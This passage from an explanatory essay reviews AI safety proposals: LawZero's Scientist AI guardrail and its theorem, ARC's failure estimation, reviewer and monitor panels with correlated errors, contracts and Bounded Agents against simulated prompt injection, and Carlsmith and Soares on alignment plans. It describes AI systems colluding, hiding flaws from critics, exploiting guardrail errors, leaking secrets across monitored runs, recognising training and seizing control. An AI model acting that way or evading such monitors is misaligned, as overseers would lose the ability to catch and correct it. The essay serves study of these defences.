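The Predictor doesn't act. An outer program, the scaffold, queries it and controls what is released. Any goals are supposed to be written into the scaffold as rules that people can audit. For example, if several forecasts of a share price would each come true once published, a rule might require the scaffold to release the least harmful one.

The scaffold's main safety rule is a guardrail. Designers describe a harmful event H in ordinary language. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor for the probability of H if the answer goes out and if it doesn't. It then computes the increase in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)):

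Δ = log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld)

If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold returns "noprediction".

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns a 55 per cent chance that the steps would work, and a 30 per cent chance that telling the user so would lead to harm. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent if the scaffold does not answer. Answering then multiplies the odds of harm by about 430, so Δ is about 6.1. With α set at 0.1, which allows the odds to rise by about a tenth, the scaffold withholds the answer.

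Designers of guaranteed safe AI want a formal specification of harm, but Bengio thinks that's impossible wherever people and society are involved. A Predictor that takes descriptions in ordinary language can account for several meanings of "harm" at once, and the estimated risk goes up if an answer seems dangerous under one of them. Designers must still describe the right harm, and the Predictor must interpret the description correctly.

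Small risks can also add up. If a hundred answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05, they all pass, but together they could raise the log-odds by 5, which would multiply the odds of harm by about 150. Bengio and colleagues say a real system would need a risk budget for the whole deployment, and they leave its design to future work. Their rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. This is usually true for a question about toxins, but may not be for an agent in the middle of a task.

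### What the theorem bounds

The main result, Theorem 5.26, concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It needs a few definitions:

- The **residual risk** a_H(Q) is the total increase in the log-odds of H, over the whole deployment, from using Q behind its guardrail instead of always withholding answers. The posterior Pₙ is the judge of this risk.
- Q is **dangerous** if a_H(Q) exceeds a limit, A_safe, that the designers choose.
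- The **loss** J(Q) measures how far Q is from Pₙ. It is zero only when the two agree on every query. A **loss band** is a group of predictors with nearly the same loss.
- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's weights are still random.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band.

The theorem states that, at every step t of training,

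Pr[the predictor at step t is dangerous] ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof uses the fact that the predictor at step t must be in some loss band. Within that band, the chance that it is dangerous is at most C_bad times the dangerous share of the band before training, and that share is at most R_shell. The chance is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, so the same bound holds for the average over bands.

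If R_shell is one in a billion and training multiplies the dangerous share by at most a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the share by a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative. The theorem assumes only that C_bad is finite, so any reassurance has to come from the separate arguments that R_shell and C_bad are small.

### Are dangerous predictors rare?

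Bengio and colleagues consider harms that no single mistake could cause. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe illness in 100 users who were healthy at the start. To let this happen, the Predictor might have to approve 100 harmful messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 mistakes is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

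An appendix gives a more general version of the argument. Suppose a predictor answers a billion possible queries, 10,000 of which matter for the harm, and its errors point in random directions. On average, a hundred-thousandth of the squared error falls on the queries that matter. The chance that at least 1 per cent falls on them is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Both calculations depend on errors being unrelated, and a neural network's errors usually aren't. A network probably applies much the same learned features to all 10,000 messages, so a single flaw, such as mistaking flattery for kindness, could make it approve every one. If one predictor in a hundred has that flaw, the share of dangerous predictors is one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but that their estimate could fail badly if harmful errors lie in directions shared by many predictors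 with similar losses. The safety case depends mainly on whether they do, and only experiments are likely to settle that.

It is also hard to know what R_shell means for a capable predictor. Training ends in the low-loss bands, where a random network almost never lands. The few that would land there are already excellent predictors, so the claim of rarity isn't obvious for them just because ordinary random networks can't carry out a complicated plan. Researchers can't collect a sample of these rare low-loss networks either.

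The argument for a small C_bad is that training contains no signal towards dangerous predictors, so it could only favour them by accident. This is plausible for elaborate plots but less convincing for a simple shared flaw. Training tends to find simple rules that work for many queries, and a simple rule can be wrong about all the dangerous queries at once.

A second result doesn't depend on either number. If the Predictor came close enough to the posterior, and the posterior were safe behind the guardrail, then the system would be safe whatever happened during training. This argument is cleaner, but it applies in the limit of unlimited computing power and assumes that the posterior is safe. Neither result shows that the evidence is good enough for the posterior to identify a real hazard.

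The safety case does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, hostile queries, poisoned data, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious worry is that a hidden goal might still arise in some part of the network that does its own planning. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a planner would have to show up in the Explainer's statements or else cause many wrong answers about harm, which would raise the loss. They concede that a network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. But a guardrail that withholds what it knows about a danger could do as much harm as one that lies about it.

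Another problem is that the Predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "well-informed people would say X". The two meanings agree on almost all the data but differ where people are mistaken, which is where an independent judgement would be most valuable. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn the intended meaning because one fact about the world can explain claims, measurements and translations in many contexts. They call this a premise to test, and suggest comparing the Predictor's answers to pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about a claim.

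*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the 2025 version of the proposal, objects that a system without goals can still give dangerous advice. If someone asked it how to cure cancer, its answer could include building an agent to do it. The guardrail is meant to catch such an answer, so safety again depends on how well the Predictor forecasts harm.

The same critic argues that nobody can learn what causes what from passive data without making assumptions or acting on the world. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally precede effects and people are usually right when they talk about causes. The newer design builds in the order of events, and its data would include the results of other people's experiments. That seems enough to learn much of what science already knows. New discoveries would require new experiments, and the critic expects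 laboratories that let their AI explore to stay ahead. Bengio and colleagues would put the exploring in the scaffold, but they have not designed such a version.

LawZero's intended first use of the Predictor, as a guardrail in front of companies' existing agents, is the hardest to defend. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that a separately trained agent could learn from past refusals where the guardrail makes mistakes, and he called the fully adversarial case "hopeless". The theorem limits the chance that training produces a bad guardrail, but not how hard an agent may search for a good guardrail's errors. Bengio proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit questions on which the guardrail is unsure. A company that adds the guardrail to an agent it has already trained would not get this protection. *AI Safety* (2026), an outside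 proposal for a wider safety architecture, sensibly treats the Predictor as one of several partly independent controls.

### What LawZero has tested

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments with Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the theory in July, presents it as a formal argument that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. One of these experiments would search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. If researchers found many, R_shell could not be small, but finding none would not prove that R_shell is small.

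Early versions may not meet the theorem's conditions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that for a first, "scrappy" system "probably the math doesn't apply", and that LawZero might demonstrate the idea by fine-tuning an existing model. The theory requires a Predictor that does not start from an ordinary language model. A fine-tuned Predictor would inherit any drives the original model picked up from imitating people, so the argument that dangerous predictors are rare among random networks would not apply to it. Such a system could still be a better monitor than current ones, but tests would have to show that it was.

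LawZero's *Research* page lists one experiment, on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers blanked out or added noise to part of a model's internal activity while it read a passage, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes blank out activity this way during training, so a model might be able to recognise training even when nothing in the text indicates it. This is another reason to doubt that a model behaves in use as it did under observation, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI would work.

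### Estimating failures from the weights

ARC looks inside the network itself for reasons to trust a model. Sampling a model's behaviour reveals little about very rare failures. If a model passes N independent tests, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less often than about 3/N. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion uses would take about three billion realistic tests.

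Someone who understood the network might be able to estimate how often it fails without observing any failures. Imagine a model that misbehaves only when three numbers in its input all exceed 3.09. If each number follows a standard bell curve, each exceeds 3.09 about once in a thousand times. If the three are independent, the model misbehaves about once in a billion times, but if they always exceed 3.09 together, it misbehaves about once in a thousand. Anyone making the estimate therefore has to find out how the numbers are related.

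ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC's researcher illustrates this by asking what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Suppose that 520 of a thousand randomly chosen numbers do. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52 per cent. A mechanistic estimator starts from a reason to expect half, and doesn't use the result for one number as evidence about any other. The thousand results therefore correct the estimate only for those thousand numbers, which moves it from 50 per cent to 50.000002 per cent. This is much closer to the truth than 52 per cent if the reason for expecting half is right, but could be badly wrong if it isn't.

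ARC's Matching Sampling Principle is a conjecture that mechanistic estimators can do at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of any given design. For one simple design, the multilayer perceptron, ARC has an algorithm that reaches a given accuracy with less computation than running the network on many sample inputs. It starts from a description of the inputs, works out the statistics of each layer from those of the layer before, and uses them to estimate the average output.

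The result applies to random weights, but training makes weights non-random. ARC hopes to detect each structure that training adds and pass it to the estimator as advice, but an ARC researcher admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. The estimator would also need a description of the inputs that real users send. ARC is willing to learn this description from samples, arguing that training may have shaped the model to fool people, whereas nothing has shaped its inputs that way. That is reasonable for ordinary users but not for an attacker, who can deliberately choose unusual inputs.

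Even a perfect method for reading finished weights might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this way, inspecting them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the network throughout training and record each structure as it forms. A company that downloaded a finished model without such a record could not rely on this method.

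## Combining parts: when errors cancel and when guarantees add up

Nobody yet has a conclusive reason to trust a very capable trained model on its own. A designer might instead combine several models so that people can rely on the combination even though they can't rely on any one of them. Companies do this when they have one employee prepare a payment and require another to approve it.

### Drexler's agency architecture

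Eric Drexler set out a version of this idea in his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. People often imagine a superintelligent AI as one entity that thinks of a plan, decides on it and carries it out. Drexler would divide this work up, much as large organisations do:

- Several AI models compete to propose plans and to criticise them.
- People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems.
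- Specialised AI agents carry out the plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule.
- Other AI systems monitor the work and report to people, who can change the plan.

Suppose one model proposes a design for a flood barrier and hides a weakness in it, and critics are asked to find flaws. Only one critic has to report the weakness, so the proposer needs every critic that can see it to stay silent.

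The obvious objection is that the AI systems might collude. Drexler replies that collusion depends on circumstances that designers control. It is easier among a few similar actors who communicate freely, interact repeatedly, can succeed even if some refuse to join in, and all know that these conditions hold. It is harder among many different actors with opposed objectives and few ways to communicate, especially if they make one-off decisions, know little about the wider situation and fail if anyone defects. Drexler expects designers to prefer the second set of conditions anyway, because varied critics find more errors. He concludes that people could safely use superintelligent systems on safety problems without first aligning each system, a conclusion Nate Soares disputes.

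Using several critics helps much more if the critics are different. Suppose there are ten critics, and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting a hidden flaw. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 89 per cent. If they are copies of one model and always decide alike, it is still 20 per cent.

Many current systems are closer to the second case. Companies run teams of copies of one model, which exchange messages and keep notes over long tasks. Designers don't have to choose critics this way, so this objection applies more to current practice than to Drexler's argument.

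Critics can also let a bad plan through without colluding, if they all have the same blind spot. Restricting communication between them doesn't prevent this, but using different models helps as long as those models make different mistakes.

### What independence is worth

When a safety property needs every trusted part to work, the parts' chances of failure add up. The risk is lower when any one of several reviewers can stop a plan, because a bad plan gets through only if they all miss the problem. If three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, all three miss the same error only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

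Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. All three then miss the 5 per cent of errors in that blind spot. Each reviewer also misses about one in nineteen of the remaining errors, but the ones that all three miss add only about 0.01 per cent to the total. So all three miss about 5 per cent of errors, fifty times as many as independent reviewers would.

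A hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would not bring the share of errors that all reviewers miss below 5 per cent. Adding one reviewer who also misses 10 per cent of errors, but independently of the others, would cut it to about 0.5 per cent.

Letting any reviewer stop a plan also blocks more good plans. If each reviewer independently rejects 5 per cent of good plans by mistake, three reviewers together reject 14 per cent and ten reject 40 per cent. Somebody then has to decide which objections are right, as the judge does in a debate. Many systems use a majority vote instead, which rejects fewer good plans but fails whenever most reviewers make the same mistake.

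### Programs written separately

Engineers have tried majority voting with software. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and the system uses the answer most programs give. The system should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that uses simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

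Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these two cases. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people tend to make mistakes in the same places. The students hadn't copied from each other, and the specification didn't cause the shared faults. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

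In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They varied the agent, the model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs found the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them.

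Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and much of the improvement probably came from outvoting it. The share with no failures improved less, from 56 per cent of single programs to 68 per cent of groups.

A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. In it, twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain.

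### Models that make the same mistakes

Models seem to share errors in reviewing as well as in programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more accurate models are more alike, using another measure of similarity. This makes it harder to choose reviewers, because the most accurate models are the natural choice but are also more likely to share errors with each other.

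Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how much nine AI judges from seven model families add to one another. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, a standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A correlation (φ) of 0 means the judges' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always err together. On Kohli's main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of this kind can never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on two others, in one case by 84.2 to 77.7 per cent.

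These figures may exaggerate the problem. Kohli's judges had to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as correct if it matched what most of 100 people had said. A third of the questions were ones people disagreed on most, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

A common remedy is to take reviewers from different model families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps. If two reviewers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

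p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two reviewers each accept 10 per cent of false claims, both accept the same false claim 4.2 per cent of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and 3.3 per cent of the time when the correlation is 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues found about this difference in correlation between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. But the share of false claims that both accepted barely changed. It fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another, because the reviewers' accuracy also mattered. Choosing a reviewer from a different family may therefore not help if that reviewer is less accurate.

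Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a pair of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose that two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim too. The test shows that they share at least 6 errors. It misses the other 4 because at least one model rejected the true claim in each of those pairs, which made its answers consistent but wrong.

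Measuring reviewers two at a time can also mislead. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors and, for any two of them, both miss 5 per cent. If all three miss the same 5 per cent, those errors get past everyone. If each pair misses a different 5 per cent, at least one reviewer catches each error. The pairwise measurements are the same in both cases.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. All 67 models gave a wrong answer on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs predicted. Seventeen cases are not many, and a few may reflect a wrong answer key or a marking program that was too strict. But if the failures are real, no way of choosing among the 67 answers could be right on more than 94.8 per cent of these problems.

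### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Developers also combine safety techniques, hoping that one will work where another fails. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. It helps little if all the techniques fail in the same circumstances, just as a panel of reviewers helps little if they all make the same mistakes.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a study from Ruhr University Bochum and the Lamarr Institute, compared seven techniques:

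- training on human feedback
- training on AI feedback
- debate
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
- iterated amplification, the scheme Christiano proposed
- representation engineering, which finds and adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty
- an early version of Scientist AI

They asked whether each technique might fail under each of seven conditions. Two are that developers are unwilling to make sacrifices for safety and that AI abilities advance suddenly. In three others, models deceive their trainers early on, collude with other models, or become broadly misaligned after narrow training. The last two are that judging work is no easier than doing it and that training generalises dangerously to new situations.

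The two kinds of feedback training and weak-to-strong generalisation need few resources and are widely compatible, but Dung and Mai conclude that these techniques share almost all their weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but need more resources. All the techniques except Scientist AI depend on training generalising well.

They are most hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering. A model that starts deceiving its trainers early might fool representation engineering, but debate might expose it. Representation engineering doesn't rely on models opposing one another, so it might still work if debaters collude. This is a good reason to study the combination, but the two failures may not be independent. A deceptive model is the kind that would collude, so it could defeat both techniques at once.

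Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They judged what could go wrong but did not measure how often the techniques fail together. Anyone relying on a combination of techniques would need that measurement, ideally from tests on models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Reviewers all do the same job, but most systems combine parts that do different jobs. Suppose a company has two AI agents. One may read confidential files but can't contact anyone outside the company. The other may email outsiders but can't open confidential files. The first agent includes a secret in a summary and passes the summary to the second, which emails it to a customer. The secret has leaked even though both agents obeyed their rules.

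*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves formally that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden goal separately may be able to reach it together. The problem predates AI agents. As *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) notes, engineers have long known that software features that work separately can clash when combined.

Nancy Leveson, who ran the missile experiment with Knight, later built an approach to safety around this problem. She argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who operate and manage it, and that nobody can establish it by examining the components one at a time. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely cause is that when the lander's legs shook as they unfolded, the software treated the signal from their sensors as a sign of landing and shut down the engines while the craft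 was still well above the ground. The shaking was normal and the software met its requirements, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

On this view, making a component more reliable doesn't necessarily make the system safer. Perfectly reliable software would still have shut down the lander's engines at the same point. Leveson proposes that designers start with the accidents they want to prevent, then work out what limits the system must enforce on its parts and how those limits could fail.

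Some failures are invisible even to a guard that watches everything an AI agent does in a single run. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, give the example of an assistant that arranges meetings. It is allowed to tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user is free at ten and at two. If the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers ten. If it is a confidential job interview, the assistant offers two. Both offers are true and permitted, but a colleague who knows the pattern and is offered two can work out that the user has an interview.

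Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot catch any leak of this kind. An innocent assistant could also have offered two o'clock, so a monitor that flagged the offer would sometimes raise a false alarm. In their tests, nine language models acting as guards approved almost every step, but detected the leak when shown both runs together.

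The monitor therefore has to compare runs or accept false alarms. If the assistant sometimes picks times at random, even two different offers are not proof, and the monitor needs enough runs to show a statistical pattern. None of the six existing guard systems that Pandey and colleagues examined makes such comparisons.

### Mutual assumptions and guarantees

Re-examining a whole system every time one part changes would be impractical. Assume-guarantee reasoning lets engineers check parts separately and then check that they fit together. Each part has a contract that specifies what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The agent assumes that another program, the policy service, supplies the correct refund limit, and it guarantees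 that its refunds stay within that limit.

Suppose the policy service has its own contract. If the company's database is correct, the service supplies the correct limit. An engineer can now connect the two:

1. The database is correct, so the service supplies the correct limit.
2. The service supplies the correct limit, so the agent's refunds stay within it.

The combined system has to assume only that the database is correct, because one part's guarantee meets the other's assumption. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) states the general rule. Write each guarantee Gᵢ in the form "if my assumption holds, I keep my promise", and let Aᵢ be the assumption. Two contracts then combine into

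- guarantee: G₁ and G₂
- assumption: (A₁ and A₂), or not (G₁ and G₂)

The second line means that when engineers work out what the surroundings must supply, they may assume that both parts meet their contracts.

Circular assumptions need more care. Suppose two robots share a corridor, and each is guaranteed to stay on its own side at any moment when the other does. Both could still cross the line at the same moment, because neither guarantee applies when the other robot is across.

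The engineer can repair the argument by bringing in time. Suppose both robots start on their own sides, and each is guaranteed to stay there for the next second if the other has stayed on its side so far. Both are on their own sides at the start, so both stay there for the first second, then for the next, and so on. Neither can cross first, and they can't cross at the same time. The circular dependence is now harmless, because each guarantee depends only on what the other robot has already done.

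*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives another way to ensure that circular promises are sound. In its simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If each agent has to be safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0, even if the team would do best with the first choosing 1 and the second choosing 0. If the second agent commits to 0, the first can safely choose 1.

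The method checks all the agents' commitments together against a model of the environment. It accepts them only if the agents can keep them all at the same time and doing so makes the whole team safe. Each agent then gets a "shield", a program that blocks any action its commitment rules out. The agents don't have to trust one another's intentions, but everyone has to trust the shields and the model of the environment.

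Combining parts still takes work when they have contracts. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) explains that engineers can reuse the proof for a module, but whether modules are compatible still depends on the combination. A contract also covers only the effects that its writers thought of. The lander's software could have had an otherwise flawless contract that wrongly assumed the leg sensors would send a signal only on landing. But engineers could at least have checked that written assumption against how the legs behaved.

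### Forbidding a combination

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) addresses the leak through a confidential file and an outside email fairly directly, by checking combinations of actions. Ordinary software outside the model records what the agents do during a session. When an agent asks to send an email, the software checks this record as well as the agent's permissions. It refuses if a confidential file has already been read in that session and the two actions are on a list of forbidden combinations. When an agent delegates work to another, the restrictions pass to the second agent, which can't remove them.

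Muruaga tested this without relying on the model to resist attack, by inserting the attacker's chosen action directly after the agent's first legitimate action, as if a prompt injection had already succeeded. On AgentDojo, 75 to 100 per cent of attempts to steal data succeeded without the protection, depending on the type of task, and none succeeded with it. The system also blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks in another collection.

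Muruaga's theorem guarantees that no forbidden combination of actions occurs if two main conditions hold. First, the list of forbidden combinations must be complete. Twenty types of action form 190 pairs, which a person could review in a day or so, but they also form 1,140 groups of three. Second, the software must decide on requests one at a time. If it handled two at once, each might pass because the record did not yet show the other. The trusted base includes the software that makes and enforces these decisions, the system that identifies users and agents, and the list itself, but not the model.

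Across 949 attacked tasks, the protection reduced the share of users' own tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The protection was also less complete against attacks that need only one harmful action. A separate check, which compares each action with the user's stated task, reduced the success rate of attempts to destroy data from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent.

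The check on combinations would not stop the scheduling assistant from revealing the job interview. The check examines one session at a time, and in each session the assistant only looks at the calendar and offers a time, as it is permitted to do. The company could forbid that combination as well, but then the assistant couldn't arrange meetings.

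## Solving a difficulty, working around it, and assuming it away

When a company stops its agents from combining two actions, the secrecy of its files no longer depends on the agents being trustworthy, though they are no more trustworthy than before. Few people object to this approach for protecting files. They object much more when someone proposes it for the central difficulty of alignment, which is controlling how a very capable system's goals carry over to new situations. Some researchers think a good enough plan can get around that difficulty, while others think such plans only hide it.

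### Avoiding, handling and solving

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), starts from two goals. The first is to avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power against their developers' and users' intentions and become the dominant actors on the planet, with people sidelined or dead. The second is to get access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than human experts at nearly every intellectual task. People who could use such a system to cure cancer but choose not to still have access.

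Losing control counts as failure. Keeping control and gaining the benefits is "victory", and keeping control while giving up some of the main benefits is "costly non-failure", which Carlsmith thinks people should accept if they have to. He then distinguishes three ways of keeping control:

| | Does anyone build superintelligent agents? | Can people safely get the agents' best work? | Can people still gain the main benefits? |
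|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | Does not arise | Yes, if narrower AI or enhanced human minds can supply them |
| Handling it | Yes | No, only on some tasks or in very restrictive conditions | Yes, if other systems or people can do the rest |
| Solving it | Yes | Yes | Yes, by definition |

Carlsmith sets a lower standard for a solution than Christiano, who required a method to keep working as learning algorithms grow more powerful and to add almost no overhead. Carlsmith asks only for safe access to one generation of superintelligent agents, which could help design the next generation or report that they can't make it safe. If they try their hardest and fail, he argues, people would hardly have done better. He accepts the odd consequence that one developer could solve the problem while a careless rival is about to lose control of its own system.

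Carlsmith's categories describe how things turn out for everyone. To judge a particular plan, it helps to take one named difficulty and ask what the plan does about it:

- **Solving** it means developing a method that gives people control over whatever was hard.
- **Working around** it means reaching the aim under stated conditions that make a solution unnecessary.
- **Assuming it away** means relying on the difficulty being absent or easy, without an argument.

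Avoiding and handling both work around the difficulty of making superintelligent agents safe at everything they can do. Even a solution in Carlsmith's sense can include work-arounds, because it requires that people get the work done safely but doesn't specify how much this depends on the AI having good motives. Some researchers therefore try to make a model safe even if it is misaligned, by limiting what it can do.

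In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares sorts other people's proposals in much the same way. John Wentworth hopes that all capable minds share a format for concepts, which researchers could learn to read and use to choose an AI's goal. Soares doubts this, but counts the plan as an attempt to solve the problem, because success would give people control over what an AI pursues. Drexler hopes that people can use narrower AI services to make the world safe before anyone needs that kind of control. Soares calls this routing around the problem.

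Soares's example of assuming a difficulty away is the argument that each step of training makes a system slightly more capable and slightly better behaved, so enough training will achieve both. This argument relies on the assumption that all the system's abilities come from training steps. Soares expects many to come from elsewhere, just as humans get much of their ability from culture and textbooks rather than genes.

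### A test for a work-around

Working around a difficulty and assuming it away can look alike, since both leave it unsolved. Someone proposing a real work-around should be able to name the difficulty, state the conditions that make solving it unnecessary, and say what evidence would show that those conditions don't hold. That evidence also has to appear early enough for someone to act on it.

CaMeL easily meets these requirements. It names prompt injection as the difficulty, and it relies on correct labels and a planner that tries to do what the user asked. If even one instruction from a stranger reached the planner, that would show the separation had failed. The Safeguarded AI programme shows why this last requirement matters. ARIA's hypothesis was definite enough for events to falsify, and when they did, ARIA moved its money.

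A plan that passes the test can still fail, because a clearly stated condition can be false. But stating the condition clearly lets other people look for the flaw. Three more ambitious plans show how much this matters.

Drexler proposes dividing superintelligent abilities among many competing services. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that safety doesn't require aligning a superintelligent entity, because nobody has to package the abilities as a single entity. He adds that aligning one wouldn't be sufficient, because the people who deploy AI may be careless or malicious, so lasting safety also requires good defences.

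The difficulty he names is that untrustworthy systems might collude to deceive people. His conditions include varied systems with limited communication, and designers who can control what information each system receives during development and use. Researchers could test these conditions by planting flaws in proposals and counting how many the critics report. The plan passes, although evidence that different models make the same mistakes already gives some reason to doubt that the systems would be varied enough. Models that can often tell when they are being tested may also work out more about their wider situation than the plan allows.

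A very different plan is to pause development of the most advanced AI worldwide and use the time to enhance human minds, for example by reproducing the workings of a human brain on a computer. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith says that, as he understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favour this plan. A person emulated this way could think very fast and run as many copies, but would start with human motives, so nobody would have to work out how to create good motives in a machine.

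This plan is explicit about the difficulty it avoids. It depends on the pause lasting long enough and on the emulation preserving a person's motives as well as their abilities. Discovering a secret training run would show that the first condition had failed, and an emulated person who no longer cared about the same things would cast doubt on the second. So the plan passes the test, but its conditions are very hard to meet. Mapping even a tiny piece of a human brain produces an enormous amount of data, so the pause would probably have to be long. In 2022 Soares himself thought that worldwide coordination of this kind "can't be done", though he encouraged people to prove him wrong.

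In one of Soares's imaginary dialogues, a speaker asked for specific ideas proposes to train the system while being aware that it might learn the wrong goals, "and hope for the best". This plan fails because the speaker recognizes the difficulty but doesn't say what would make the training good enough, so nothing could count as a sign that it wasn't.

Soares wrote both sides of the dialogue and warned that he was probably misrepresenting people. Rohin Shah, one of the two researchers he had in mind, summarised his actual plan as strengthening oversight as much as possible, so that it catches problems in both the model's results and its reasoning. This plan comes much closer to passing. It depends on overseers recognising problems in time, and experimenters can test that by planting problems for them to find. Researchers might do the same daily work under either description, but critics can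 tell which assumption to check only from Shah's.

### The case against dividing a system

Soares's reply to Drexler takes only a few sentences. Spelled out, with the reasoning behind it, the argument runs:

1. Work that is useful enough to make the world safe needs general capability.
2. General capability brings the central difficulty with it, because a system's goals may not carry over as its abilities grow.
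3. A divided system is therefore either too weak to matter or contains the whole alignment problem in one of its parts.
4. Even if a divided system could do the job, an undivided one may arrive first and cause a catastrophe.

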